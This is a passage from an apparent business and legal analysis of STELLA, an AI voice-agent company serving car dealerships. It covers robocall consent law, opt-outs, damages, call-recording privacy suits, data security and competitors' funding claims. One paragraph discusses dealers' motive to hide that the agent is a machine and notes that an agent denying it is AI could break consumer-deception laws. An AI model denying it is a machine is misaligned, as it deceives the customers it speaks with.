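A dealership would take a considerable risk if it tried to avoid the restrictions by having an employee dial and then hand the call to the software, although some court decisions suggest this could work. Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* describes an October 2025 case in which a live operator called a man and a recording played when the operator tried to transfer him. The court found no violation. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals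 court for the western states, held that the ban covers only how a call is "made or initiated", according to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026). But neither case involved an AI agent that conducts most of the conversation. The FCC also said in 2024 that the restrictions apply when a live agent controls an artificial voice to make it seem that the agent is speaking, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

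Text messages are legally safer because the act restricts them only if the sender uses an autodialer, which the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". Software that picks customers from a dealership's records by the date of their last repair order probably doesn't fit that description.

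Marketing texts and calls, including calls by employees, must still follow the national do-not-call list. A business may call a customer on the list without asking permission for 18 months after her last purchase, but a campaign to win back inactive customers will include many who are past that limit. Customers can sue over repeated calls, but whether they can sue over texts depends on the court. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, decided in 2026 that a text is not a "telephone call" for such lawsuits, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026).

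### Service reminder or sales call?

The FCC requires written consent for telemarketing with an artificial voice. The customer has to sign an agreement, on paper or electronically, that clearly allows marketing calls with an artificial voice to a particular number, and the dealership can't make signing a condition of buying anything. Consent for "informational" calls, which contain no advertising or telemarketing, doesn't have to be written. A customer who gives the dealership her number as a way to reach her has normally consented to these calls.

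The FCC considers a call telemarketing if its purpose is to encourage someone to buy or rent something. Calls about service often inform and sell at the same time.

| What the software says | Likely category | Consent under the FCC's rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Your appointment is tomorrow at 8:15." | Informational | Any express consent |
| "Your car is ready to collect." | Informational | Any express consent |
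| "Your car has a safety recall, and the repair is free." | Informational | Any express consent |
| "You're due for an oil change. Shall I book it?" | Disputed, probably telemarketing | Written, to be safe |
| "Brake service is $50 off this month." | Telemarketing | Written |

A voice agent can also change a call's category partway through. If it confirms tomorrow's appointment and then offers new wiper blades, the call includes a sales pitch. A dealership that has only the customer's number on file would have to stop the agent from making such offers.

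Catalyst is meant to create demand for service, so most of its calls would probably count as telemarketing. The people it is meant to reach are the least likely to have signed anything recently. A dealership can add a consent line to the form customers sign when they drop off a car, but this doesn't help with customers who stopped coming two years ago.

### How far must courts follow the FCC?

Under the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, courts no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of the act. Sidley's *Maryland District Court Relies on Loper Bright* explains that judges in civil enforcement cases must now interpret the statute themselves. Some courts have already rejected the requirement that consent be written.

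The most important decision so far is the Fifth Circuit's *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX* (2026), which involved calls much like those a service department makes. Radley Bradford gave his cell phone number to a pest-control company when he signed up for its service plan. The company later left him recorded messages to schedule a "renewal inspection", and he booked the inspections and renewed the plan four times. He then sued because he had never agreed to the calls in writing.

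The district court had decided that the calls weren't telemarketing, but the Fifth Circuit found that it didn't need to settle that question. Congress required "prior express consent", and a law dictionary from around the time of the act defined express consent as given orally or in writing. The FCC had therefore added a condition that the statute doesn't contain. Bradford had consented because he gave his number so that the company could contact him, didn't limit the purpose and never objected.

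The decision helps dealerships in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but less than it seems to. The judges gave weight to Bradford's "continuing relationship" with the company, but a driver who has switched to another garage no longer has that relationship. Bradford also argued that giving a company a phone number is only implied consent, but the judges refused to consider this fully because he raised it too late, and another customer could raise it at the start.

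Elsewhere the position varies:

| Court | Decision | Is written consent still required there? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi) | Oral consent is enough, February 2026 | No, under the federal act |
| Federal district court in Maryland | Rejected the written-consent rule, 2026 | Unsettled, because other judges there need not follow it |
| Eleventh Circuit (Florida, Georgia, Alabama) | Struck down extra consent conditions in January 2025 and criticized the written-consent rule | Yes, for now |
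| Courts that have not ruled on it | None | Yes, for now |

An analysis on JD Supra predicts an eventual challenge to the rule in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers STELLA's home state. JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements* notes that the Fifth Circuit did not strike down the regulation itself. Other courts can therefore still apply it. According to JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit holds written consent not required for telemarketing calls*, state telemarketing laws may separately require written consent, and a dealership that relies on oral consent needs a record of it. A group with stores in several states would be wise to get signatures everywhere, because doing so costs little and a customer may sue in an unexpected place where the law is different.

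The same independence means that courts could disagree with the FCC about AI voices, but that seems much less likely. The relevant part of the act does not contain the word "written", but it does contain "artificial", and a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense.

The FCC may loosen some rules. In September 2026 it asked for comments on a petition by the advocacy group Club for Growth to allow political robocalls to cell phones without consent, including calls with AI voices. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out the National Consumer Law Center's objections. The petition concerns political calls, so it would not directly allow dealerships to make marketing robocalls without consent.

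### How a customer withdraws consent

The FCC changed the rules on withdrawing consent in an order released on 1 October 2026 and due to take effect on 25 November. The new rules let a customer opt out of one category of informational call, such as satisfaction surveys, and still receive others, such as appointment reminders. They replace a stricter rule, planned for January 2027, under which one request would have stopped all of these calls.

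An opt-out from a marketing call ends consent to all marketing robocalls from that business. According to Wiley's summary of the order, *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, a business may now also choose an exclusive opt-out method if it clearly discloses the method in the call or text. The method can be a spoken or keypad command, a standard reply such as "stop", or a website or phone number. A business that chooses none of these must accept any reasonable opt-out request.

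For marketing calls with an artificial voice, the dealership has to offer the spoken or keypad opt-out option anyway, according to the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the September draft of the order. It must also act on an opt-out request within ten business days, and the FCC is considering a shorter limit. A voice agent has to recognize "please don't call me again" as an opt-out, and the request has to reach every system from which the dealership draws its call lists. If the request is stored only in the agent's log, the dealership may call the same customer in next month's campaign.

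A phone number in a dealership's old records may now belong to a stranger who hasn't consented to its calls. The FCC points callers to its Reassigned Numbers Database to check whether a number may have a new owner. This check matters more for a campaign aimed at customers who haven't visited for years than for one that confirms next week's appointments.

### What 10,000 unlawful calls could cost

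A person who receives an unlawful robocall can sue for her actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. If the caller acted willfully or knowingly, the court may triple the amount, as the legal reference site PolicyRisk summarizes the provision. For 10,000 unlawful calls:

- At $500 each: 10,000 × $500 = $5 million
- At the maximum of $1,500 each: 10,000 × $1,500 = $15 million

A dealership group could reach that number quickly, for example by calling 2,500 customers four times each. The possible gain is tiny by comparison. If 3% of the calls led to a service visit, at the $247 of gross profit per visit used in the break-even example, the campaign would earn about $74,000 in gross profit.

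Few defendants pay the statutory maximum. Most people who receive an unwanted call never sue, so the large sums depend on class actions, and a court may refuse to let one proceed. Kelley Drye reports that a federal court in Pennsylvania refused in early 2026 because there was no reliable way to identify the class members. That defense might not help a dealership much, because its software logs each call and the customer it was meant for. Class actions that do proceed usually settle for much less than the maximum.

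Consumer protection cases in federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of telemarketing disputes, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*.

### Does the dealer or the software supplier pay?

Either the dealership or the company that places its calls may be liable, because the FCC's telemarketing rule covers anyone who initiates a call or causes someone else to initiate it. A dealership that orders a campaign is an obvious defendant even if it places none of the calls itself. In *Bradford*, another company placed the calls for Sovereign Pest, and nobody disputed that the court should treat them as Sovereign's own.

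Under earlier FCC decisions, a company that only supplies a calling tool is usually not the caller if its client decides whom to call, when, and with what message. That defense weakens as the software makes more of these decisions, such as by finding inactive customers, choosing when to call them, and composing each sentence.

In a recent decision, the Maryland court that rejected the written-consent rule remarked that there "may be cause to reevaluate" whether one company can be liable under the act for another's calls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *"Strike Two" For TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* (2026). Such a change could reduce the dealer's share of the risk, but the court only remarked on the question, so a dealership can't count on it.

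Contracts often determine who ultimately pays. A supplier might promise to cover a dealership's losses if the software calls someone who had opted out, while the dealership promises that its customers had consented. Such a promise only helps if the company that made it can pay. STELLA probably raised around $10 million in new money in the Series B, so it could hardly pay a $15 million judgment without insurance. The dealership groups that own shares in STELLA could lose money both as defendants and as investors.

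### Recording and reusing customers' calls

Federal law allows a business to record a call if one party consents, and the business can be that party. About a dozen states, including Florida and California, generally require everyone's consent. Dealerships usually play a notice at the start of the call, since a caller who hears it and stays on the line has normally consented. A dealership near a state border needs the notice even if its own state doesn't require one.

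A caller may agree to let the dealership record a call without knowing that an outside supplier is also listening. California courts have disagreed on when such a supplier counts as an eavesdropper. Some judges compare it to a tape recorder that the business rents, as long as it doesn't use the recordings for its own purposes. Others ask only whether it is able to do so.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called Verizon and other companies sued over Google software that transcribed and analyzed customer service calls. In 2025, a federal court in California let the case continue because Google allegedly was able to use the calls to improve its AI models, whether or not it had done so.

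*Taylor v. ConverseNow* is closer to STELLA's business. A woman phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza, and a ConverseNow voice agent took the order. She alleged that ConverseNow recorded her and used customers' calls to improve its products. The court again allowed wiretapping claims to proceed. Both rulings came early, when a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so neither established that the companies had broken the law.

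The amounts at stake can exceed those for robocalls. When the court issued these rulings, California's privacy law allowed $5,000 per violation, so 10,000 unlawfully recorded calls could in theory cost $50 million. A dealership that buys a voice agent therefore has good reason to ask whether the supplier may use recordings and transcripts to train its software. Forbidding this in the contract and mentioning the supplier in a notice to callers would both help. But a ban on training would deprive the supplier of real calls, which are some of the best material for teaching software to understand accents and repair requests.

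### Must the software say that it is a machine?

Federal law doesn't generally require businesses to tell callers that they are talking to AI. A business that makes calls with an artificial voice has to identify itself at the start of the call, but it doesn't have to describe the technology. The FCC proposed an AI disclosure requirement in August 2024, but its October 2026 order dealt with opt-outs and fraud alerts instead.

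Some states go further. Since 2024, Utah has required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer clearly asks. Maine passed a broader law in 2025 that requires businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI if the customers might reasonably believe they are talking to a person. It covers both speech and text. California's older law on bots applies to online accounts, so it doesn't cover an ordinary phone call.

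Disclosing that the agent is a machine does a dealership little harm on inbound calls, since a customer who wants an appointment has a reason to stay on the line. On sales calls, disclosure may lose the dealership many sales, as the sharp drop in purchases in Luo and colleagues' experiment suggests. Dealers therefore have a motive to stay silent where the law allows it, but an agent that denies being a machine when asked could still violate general laws against deceiving consumers.

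### Protecting the data behind the calls

Most franchised dealerships arrange loans or leases, so the Federal Trade Commission treats them as financial institutions. Its Safeguards Rule requires them to have a written security program, put a qualified person in charge, limit access to customer information, encrypt it and use multi-factor authentication. Dealerships with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of the paperwork. If someone obtains unencrypted information on 500 or more consumers without authorization, the dealership must notify the agency within 30 days of discovering it.

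The rule also requires dealerships to choose suppliers that can protect the data, require safeguards by contract and reassess the suppliers periodically. The SOC 2 compliance that STELLA advertises is useful evidence that it can protect the data, but dealerships still need the contractual safeguards and periodic reassessments.

The access that makes a voice agent useful also increases the damage an error or breach could cause. STELLA's software doesn't need a customer's credit application to book a brake inspection, but the DMS may hold it, so a dealership should find out which records the software can see and whether it can change them. The June 2024 attack on CDK Global showed that a security failure at one supplier can disrupt thousands of dealerships for days.

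## How does STELLA compare with its rivals?

Numa, STELLA's best-documented rival, has raised more than twice as much money and, unlike STELLA, has said how many dealerships use its software. Several younger companies have raised Series A rounds about as large as STELLA's Series B. STELLA's connections to dealership software should slow newcomers, but Numa has many of the same connections. STELLA's best protection is probably its sales partners, especially Reynolds and Reynolds.

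### STELLA and Numa

Numa began in 2017 as Number AI, which helped small businesses answer text messages sent to their landline numbers. It later narrowed its focus to car dealerships. Its software now answers calls, texts and chats, books service visits, follows up on sales inquiries and fills in routine warranty paperwork, so it competes with most of what STELLA sells.

Numa announced its $45 million Series C on 16 November 2026, fifteen weeks after STELLA's announcement. The figures below come mainly from Popa and from Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI startup Numa raises $45 million to help car dealerships*.

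| | Numa | STELLA | Who gave Numa's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | $45 million Series C, November 2026 | $22.1 million Series B, August 2026, including converted notes | Numa |
| Previous financing | $32 million Series B, October 2024 | $11 million convertible loan, December 2024 | Numa |
| Total raised | $96 million | Not disclosed (roughly $40 million by estimate) | Numa |
| Valuation | $500 million after the investment | Not disclosed | An unnamed source |
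| Dealerships | More than 1,500 | Not disclosed | Numa |
| Employees | About 160 | Not disclosed | Fortune, without a stated source |
| Revenue | Tripled in a year, no amount given | Not disclosed | Numa |
| Appointments booked | More than 4 million | Not disclosed | Numa |

The gap in new cash is probably wider than the gap between the two headline figures. Numa put its total funding at $50 million in August and $96 million by November, so it apparently counted the whole Series C as new cash. If about $10 million of STELLA's round was new, Numa raised more than four times as much new cash as STELLA, rather than twice as much.

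Numa's $500 million valuation is the least certain number in the table, because Numa did not publish a valuation and Grigera Naón attributes the figure to a source familiar with the company. It is at least plausible. At that valuation, the new investors would own 9% of Numa, which is the median stake that software companies sell in a Series C, according to *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B* (Walker, 2026).

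Numa also has a lead investor from outside the car business, which STELLA's announcement lacked. Blue Cloud Ventures, a venture capital firm, led Numa's Series C and was not among the backers Numa had listed in August. STELLA's lead investor was a customer that had already held a stake for three years.

#### How reliable are Numa's numbers?

The dealership count is the most believable figure because it has grown steadily over several announcements. Numa had over 600 dealerships in October 2024, according to Digital Dealer's *Numa Raises $32 million to Power the AI-Native Auto Dealership* (2024), more than 1,300 in April 2026 and more than 1,500 in November. That is an increase of about 36 a month. Some of these dealerships are in Canada, so Numa has at most 9% of the roughly 17,000 franchised dealerships in the United States. Most of the market is still open to its rivals.

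Numa (2026) reported in April that its revenue had increased by 200%, or tripled. In August and again in November, it claimed to have tripled its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions. These may all be roughly the same increase, and without a starting figure they don't show how large the business is.

Numa's published count of calls can't be right. In August it claimed to have handled more than 1 billion calls for its 1,300 dealerships, or about 770,000 each. The dealership in the break-even example receives 1,500 service calls a month. If service makes up a third of all calls, the dealership receives 4,500 a month in total and would need 14 years to reach 770,000, but Numa is nine years old. *Built for how Ford dealers operate*, Numa's sales page for Ford dealers, gives a much more believable figure of 150 million calls. By November Numa was claiming 1 billion "conversations",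 which could include texts and chats.

The same sales page advertises $1.2 million a year in "added profit" per dealership. This looks like Numa's estimate of lost revenue, which was already too high, relabeled as profit.

STELLA has said less than Numa, which gives it the small advantage of having made fewer claims that outsiders can disprove. But a dealer choosing between the two can at least ask Numa for a reference from one of 1,500 stores.

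### What a carmaker's approval is worth

Dealerships mostly choose and pay for their own software, but a carmaker can influence the choice by approving certain suppliers. The carmaker checks the supplier once on behalf of all its dealers, lists the product, and sometimes negotiates a price or connects the product to its own customer data. The supplier must then persuade each dealership to sign, as Popa points out about Numa's approvals.

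On 24 August 2026, three weeks after STELLA announced its financing, Numa announced that FordDirect, a joint venture between Ford and its franchised dealers, had selected it as a supplier. The selection gave Numa access to more than 3,000 Ford and Lincoln stores, of which it had already signed more than 170, or about 6%, without the program. If the program brought in another 5%, or 150 stores, at a hypothetical $3,000 a month each, Numa would gain $5.4 million a year in revenue. That would be valuable for a company of this size, but far less than access to 3,000 dealers suggests.

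#### Has Numa replaced STELLA at Ford?

Nothing in the announcement suggests that it has, and the program isn't exclusive. Numa's release calls the company "a strategic AI vendor" and quotes FordDirect's chief executive, Chris Thornton, welcoming Numa to a "lineup". On its page for Ford dealers, Numa refers to "every vendor in this program".

Podium (2025), which sells AI tools for answering customers' messages, joined FordDirect's suppliers in August 2025 with "exclusive pricing" for Ford and Lincoln dealers, meaning a special price rather than a sole contract. FordDirect listed STELLA in its online shop in September 2025 and invited dealers to schedule a demonstration. It is unconfirmed whether STELLA was still listed when Numa joined a year later.

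On its sales page, Numa acknowledges that unnamed "voice AI vendors" can answer inbound calls around the clock and book service appointments, the two jobs on which STELLA built its business. Numa claims to differ in what it does afterwards, such as texting customers about a repair's progress or alerting a manager when a customer sounds unhappy. A dealership that only wants its phone answered may not care about these extras. FordDirect's listing for STELLA also mentions alerts and analytics, so the difference may be smaller than Numa claims.

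#### GM, Stellantis and Nissan

General Motors has approved Numa too, and more than 240 GM stores use it. Numa says that reply times at those stores fell from 23 hours to 24 minutes. However, in the Ford release, Numa gave nearly 23 hours as the average for dealerships in general, so the 23-hour figure may not come from the GM stores.

Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Ram and Chrysler, has approved Numa for about 3,000 more stores, but Popa doesn't say how many of them use it. About 410 of Numa's 1,500 customers are known Ford and GM stores, and most of the rest must have come from other brands. Numa's customers include a large Toyota dealership and a Honda one, so a supplier can evidently grow without approval from Ford, GM or Stellantis.

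STELLA's clearest current approval is from Nissan. As of June 2026, STELLA AI had a page in Nissan's enrollment program where dealers could compare packages and sign up. The approval covers follow-up on sales inquiries, not the service calls STELLA is better known for. How many Nissan dealers have enrolled is not public, so enrollment can't be compared with Numa's 170 and 240 stores.

### Younger and smaller rivals

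STELLA has well-funded competitors besides Numa. Flai, which three Uruguayans founded in 2025, raised $27 million in October 2026, according to Larronda's *Flai, startup de IA creada por uruguayos en San Francisco* (2026). Mia Labs raised $20 million in January, bringing its total to $29 million, according to Car Dealership Guy's *Mia Labs raises $20M in fresh capital* (2026). Toma, the rival whose directory lists STELLA's connections, announced $17 million in funding in 2025. Lokam, which sells voice agents that follow up with dealerships' customers, by contrast raised only $350,000 in its 2026 round, according to Zulovich's *Lokam.ai hires new sales director* (2026).

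| Company | Round | Amount | Investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| STELLA | Series B, August 2026 | $22.1 million, including converted notes | Maroone USA (lead) |
| Flai | Series A, October 2026 | $27 million | Base10, First Round, Toyota Ventures |
| Mia Labs | Series A, January 2026 | $20 million | Permanent Capital Ventures (lead), Norwest |
| Toma | Series A, 2025 | $17 million | Andreessen Horowitz (lead), Y Combinator, Holman |
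| Lokam | Unnamed round, 2026 | $350,000 | Scott Falcone, a dealer (lead) |

STELLA has been selling to dealerships for longer than Flai has existed, yet Flai's Series A was larger than STELLA's Series B. If only about $10 million of STELLA's round was new, then Toma and Mia Labs also raised more new money in their latest rounds. STELLA's rivals can therefore afford to hire salespeople and engineers at least as fast as it can. STELLA hasn't necessarily raised less overall, because it also had a $19.7 million Series A.

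Venture capital funds led the Toma and Mia Labs rounds, but people in car retailing also invested in both companies. One of them, Yossi Levi, invested in both and founded the trade outlet Car Dealership Guy, which is a reason to read its coverage of them with some care. The outlet reports that Mia has booked more than 130,000 appointments and saved over 1.5 million hours of human work. That is more than 11 hours per appointment, whereas Car Wars says an employee can book one in under five minutes. Either the reported saving is wrong or nearly all of it comes from work other than booking appointments.

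Podium, which also sells to many other kinds of local business, may have more dealership customers than Numa. It reported 1,800 dealers using its AI in August 2025, eight months before Numa passed 1,300. But the two counts measure different things, because Podium's product mainly answers inquiries by text, web chat and social media. That makes Podium a more direct threat to STELLA's lead follow-up than to its phone answering.

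#### A rival with $350,000

Lokam is a small competitor whose agents call people who visited a showroom and left without buying. STELLA wants to do something similar with Catalyst, though Catalyst focuses mostly on service. Falcone, who owns two dealerships in the Chicago area, used Lokam's software before he led its funding round, much as Maroone did with STELLA.

Lokam has published more specific results than STELLA. The company says that in its first 21 days at Prestige Kia, its software re-engaged 110 people who had not bought, passed 27 of them to the sales team and led to four sales with $20,320 in gross profit. Lokam says the dealership would otherwise have lost those sales. But there was no comparison group, and some people who leave a showroom come back without being contacted. If two of the four buyers would have returned anyway, only about half the profit came from using the software.

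Lokam also reports growing 45% a month in the nine months since it launched. That compounds to about 28-fold growth, which could take a company from two dealerships to 57. A young company can sustain that rate only while it is very small. Lokam's claim that it put a working voice agent into several dealerships with $350,000 matters more for STELLA, because that is less than 2% of the $22.1 million STELLA raised.

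#### Patents

Numa may try to slow competitors in court. NumberAI, Inc., apparently Numa's legal name, sued Flai in Delaware on 22 July 2026 for infringing two patents (GreyB, *NumberAI, Inc. v. Flai Technologies Inc*). It had filed a similar suit against Dream Lab AI five weeks earlier (GreyB, *NumberAI, Inc. v. Dream Lab AI, Inc*). Neither suit names STELLA.

The lawsuits could still affect STELLA. If the patents cover a common step, such as looking up a caller's record before answering, a win for Numa would put other suppliers at risk. If they cover something narrow, a competitor could probably design around them. Defending a patent case through trial often costs millions of dollars, which Numa could spend more easily than STELLA. But STELLA's product came to market in early 2022, so its early software could help show that an idea in a later Numa patent application was not new.

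### Is $22.1 million a normal Series B?

The total looks ordinary for a Series B in 2026, but the new money looks small.

Average deal size is not a useful benchmark for STELLA's round because a few enormous rounds inflate it. American software companies raised $357.7 billion in 4,780 deals between mid-2025 and mid-2026, or about $75 million per deal, according to J.P. Morgan's *Innovation Economy Update* (2026). In the first half of 2026, rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of all US venture dollars, according to Dina's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (2026).

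Medians are more useful, and Carta, a financial software company that keeps share records for start-ups, publishes some. Walker, who runs its research team, used more than 1,000 rounds from the six months to April 2026. Software companies sold 12% to 13% of their shares in the median Series B. The median valuation of AI companies at Series A, one stage earlier, was $90 million.

These two numbers suggest that a typical AI company, worth $90 million and selling 12% to 13% of its shares, would raise roughly $11 million to $12 million. Companies are normally worth more by their Series B. If the valuation doubled to $180 million, selling the same percentage would raise $22 million to $23 million, close to STELLA's $22.1 million. The doubling is an assumption, but STELLA's round would look unusually large or small only if the true increase were very different.

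If STELLA sold a median stake for $22.1 million, investors valued it at $170 million to $184 million after the round. If it sold that stake for only $10 million in new money, the valuation would be $77 million to $83 million, below that of the median AI company at Series A. STELLA may have sold a larger or smaller stake than the median, and Walker warns founders that their round "is not a 'median' round". A valuation near $184 million would require investors to believe that STELLA had spent the money from its converted notes well.

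More than 60% of the venture capital that companies on Carta raised in the first quarter of 2026 went to AI companies, and Series B valuations had risen 17.2% in a year, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026). In that market, an AI company with fast-growing sales should have found it fairly easy to attract an outside fund. STELLA may have preferred dealers because they are also customers, or funds may have been less interested.

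### Do connections and data protect STELLA?

Cheaper AI models threaten STELLA mainly by making it easier to start a rival. They hardly change the cost of running the service. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for its voice model, so 1,500 three-minute service calls a month cost $225. If that price fell to zero, a supplier that charges $3,000 a month would save only 7.5% of its revenue.

Building the agent was the hard part in 2022, when STELLA depended on years of work at Telepathy Labs to hold even a simple conversation. A new company can now rent a speech model and buy the surrounding software from a general supplier such as Vapi, which raised a $50 million Series B in May 2026, as Popa notes. Vapi doesn't need to know about cars because its customers can add that knowledge themselves, and they can start selling with far less than $22 million.

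#### Connections

A newcomer's agent has to read from and write to the dealership's systems. Each connection needs permission from the system's supplier, technical work and testing with real appointments, and the supplier may charge for access. STELLA has been building these connections since 2022, which gives it a lead over a company that started last year.

STELLA has no such lead over Numa, which lists connections to Reynolds, CDK, Tekion, Dealertrack, PBS, DealerBuilt, Xtime and Dealer-FX. At least five of these also connect to STELLA. Reynolds is a shareholder in STELLA but also works with Numa, presumably because dealers who pay for Reynolds's main system want a choice of voice agents.

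The barrier may also get lower for newcomers. In June 2026 QoreAI launched a platform that combines a dealership's data, with Lokam as its first partner for AI agents (Overby, 2026, *QoreAI launches unified dealership data platform, adds Lokam.ai as application partner*). If such platforms work well, a start-up could build one connection instead of a dozen. But to replace STELLA's direct connections, the platforms would have to let AI agents enter appointments as well as read records.

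#### Data

Investors in this market often describe data as protection against competitors. In July 2026, FM Capital, a venture fund that dealers help to finance, bought more shares in STELLA's competitor Impel. The fund's managing partner praised Impel's "deep vertical data", meaning data from a single industry (Zulovich, 2026, *FM Capital completes follow-on investment with Impel*).

The case that STELLA's data gives it an advantage over rivals is weaker than it sounds. Customer and repair records come from dealerships, which can also share them with competitors. STELLA itself collects call recordings and outcomes, which could show, for example, how customers describe a failing transmission. Numa has very likely collected more of these, if its figure of 150 million calls is anywhere near right. Contracts or privacy law may also limit how either company uses them. As general models improve,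 they require fewer examples from car dealerships to interpret a complaint about squealing brakes.

Knowledge of a particular dealership is harder to copy. A voice agent that has been used at one store for two years has settings for which technician handles diesel engines and which jobs the manager never wants on a Saturday. A new supplier would have to set all this up again, which discourages switching, but only up to a point. If switching cost a dealership $5,000 in staff time and mistaken bookings, a competitor that charged $500 less a month would make up for it within ten months.

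FM Capital's investment in Impel also weakens another possible advantage of STELLA, its ties to dealers. The fund's backers include 56 large dealer groups with more than 1,100 locations, so Impel can also approach dealers who have an indirect stake in it. Dealers who invest through a fund probably feel less attached to the company than those who invest directly, though. STELLA may still get better advice from a group such as Maroone, which uses the product every day.

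#### Distribution

The companies that supply a dealership's main software are in the strongest position because they already have its records, a contract and a salesperson who visits regularly. Tekion added four products to its set of AI agents in June 2026 (Zulovich, 2026, *Tekion deploys 4 new additions to agentic AI suite*), and Reynolds has its own agent for dealership staff. Either could include a voice agent in a larger contract at a price that an independent supplier can't match.

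This makes the partnership with Reynolds more valuable to STELLA than any single connection. Numa can also write an appointment into a Reynolds system, but Reynolds promotes Appointment AI, which it developed with STELLA, to its own customers. Solera's ServiceAgent AI gives STELLA a similar route to Solera's customers. Numa has tried to solve the same problem by buying companies. It acquired Ficus, which makes AI software for car sales, and then SocketTime, which makes scheduling tools for service departments (Overby, 2026, *Numa acquires fixed-ops software company*). Numa therefore owns part of the system that STELLA still has to reach through other companies.

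Relying on partners is risky because they can change their minds. If STELLA could no longer reach dealerships through Reynolds, it would have to compete for each one directly, against companies with similar connections and in some cases more cash.

That would most likely push down prices. Suppose STELLA spends $610,000 a month more than its customers pay, which would have used up the December 2024 loan in 18 months. At $3,000 a month per dealership, it would need about 200 more customers to cover the shortfall, not counting the cost of serving them. If competition cut the price of new contracts to $1,500, it would need about 400, and its existing customers would soon ask for the lower price too.
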